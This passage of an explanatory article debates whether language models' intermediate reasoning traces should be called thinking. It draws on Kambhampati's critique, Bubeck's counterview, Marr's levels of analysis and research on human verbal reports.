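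Even this limited result undermines the inference from "I can follow it" to "the model reasons this way". To follow a trace, readers have to see why each sentence is reasonable given the ones before it. They supply those reasons from their own knowledge of arithmetic, and could do so just as easily if the text had been produced in some other way. In the sprint problem, the question gives the length of each sprint as 60 metres, which is a good reason to write that length whatever caused the model to write it. Being able to follow a trace is therefore evidence about the text and its reader, while evidence about the model has to come from interventions like these deletions or from measurements of its internal state.

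### Should anyone call traces thoughts?

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, which also ran the maze experiments, thinks it is harmful to call intermediate tokens "reasoning" or "thinking". The group presented a position paper on this, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) explains Kambhampati's argument.

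The argument starts from experiments in which the quality of the answer did not depend on the meaning of the trace, such as those with swapped maze records and rows of dots. These results would be surprising if the meaning of the text produced the answer. Kambhampati also doubts that a model would describe its reasoning before giving a solution, because a correct description is harder to produce than a good guess.

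His own hypothesis is that models perform "approximate retrieval", which falls between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching. The tokens of a trace make the model more likely to produce a suitable continuation, much as people mutter to themselves to jog their memory. Related words may help even if they don't form an argument. If he is right, calling this "thinking" would mislead researchers in the way that the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned about in 1976. A programmer who names a routine "UNDERSTAND" may come to believe that it understands, so McDermott suggested calling it "G0034" until someone could show that it did. Pradeep Dasigi of the Allen Institute for AI also worries that researchers who take traces too seriously may overlook better ways of getting accurate answers.

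Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI takes the opposite view, that "the model is reasoning like a human would". He points to an OpenAI model's 2026 proof that settled the unit distance problem, a famous question in geometry, and says that anyone can read the chain of thought. However, OpenAI released a summary that two experts had rewritten with the help of another model. A rewritten summary can make the mathematics easier to check, but it is poor evidence of how the model found the proof.

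The proof is a problem for Kambhampati's hypothesis. No one could retrieve a solution that didn't exist, so "retrieval" has to include combining known pieces into a new argument, which is harder to distinguish from reasoning. The experiments with larger models, such as the one in which random digits ruined the training, also indicate that the content of traces matters more than the comparison to muttering suggests. But these results don't show that the process is human, because a model can depend on the numbers in its trace without using the surrounding sentences as a person would.

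A more moderate reply is that cognitive concepts can be useful without assuming that people and models work alike. Singh and colleagues defend their use of the term "working memory" this way, as an abstraction that helps describe how a model learns. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* makes the idea more precise by borrowing from the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished between what a system computes, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out that procedure. A person and a model can compute the same thing by different procedures, so "both check their results" may accurately describe what they do even if they check in different ways.

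This reply is convincing as long as each concept comes with a test. "Backtracking" is harmless if it means that the text returns to an earlier step, because anyone can check for that. It becomes misleading if it also implies that the model noticed a mistake. The geometry trace showed this with two nearly identical self-checks, only one of which changed anything. Kambhampati's warning applies to this second meaning, which defenders of cognitive concepts mostly don't need.

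### Human speech is incomplete too

There is no ideal record of human thought to compare with a model's trace. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* cites the psychologists Ericsson and Simon's work on verbal reports for the point that people reasoning aloud omit steps they have practised enough to do automatically. An adult who adds 8 and 7 aloud, for example, just says "fifteen". This may be one reason the models' traces contained more of most elements than the people's, who may have done more checking and planning than they put into words. Thinking aloud may also change the reasoning being recorded, since having to explain one's reasoning can worsen performance on some tasks, as Singh and colleagues note.

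Brain research suggests a deeper gap between speech and thought. Arthur summarises imaging studies in which one set of regions responds selectively to language, while a different network is active during mathematics and unfamiliar problems. Some people with aphasia, a loss of language usually caused by brain damage, can still reason logically. De Varda suspects something similar holds for models. Their traces often contain errors or nonsense before a correct answer, which suggests to him that the real computation happens in an abstract form and not in the words.

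The parallel between human speech and a model's trace is limited. A person who stops talking can usually keep thinking, because speech reports on thinking that doesn't depend on it. But a model uses its trace to compute what comes next, so the trace is part of the reasoning. A closer human equivalent is writing down intermediate results during a long multiplication. Such notes are often useful but seldom complete, and other people can't always read them.

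If much of human thinking happens without words, human writing contains only part of what a model would need to learn to think like a person. People wrote most of the solutions and explanations in its training data for other people to read. A model trained on them could learn to explain its answers as a person would while reaching them quite differently.
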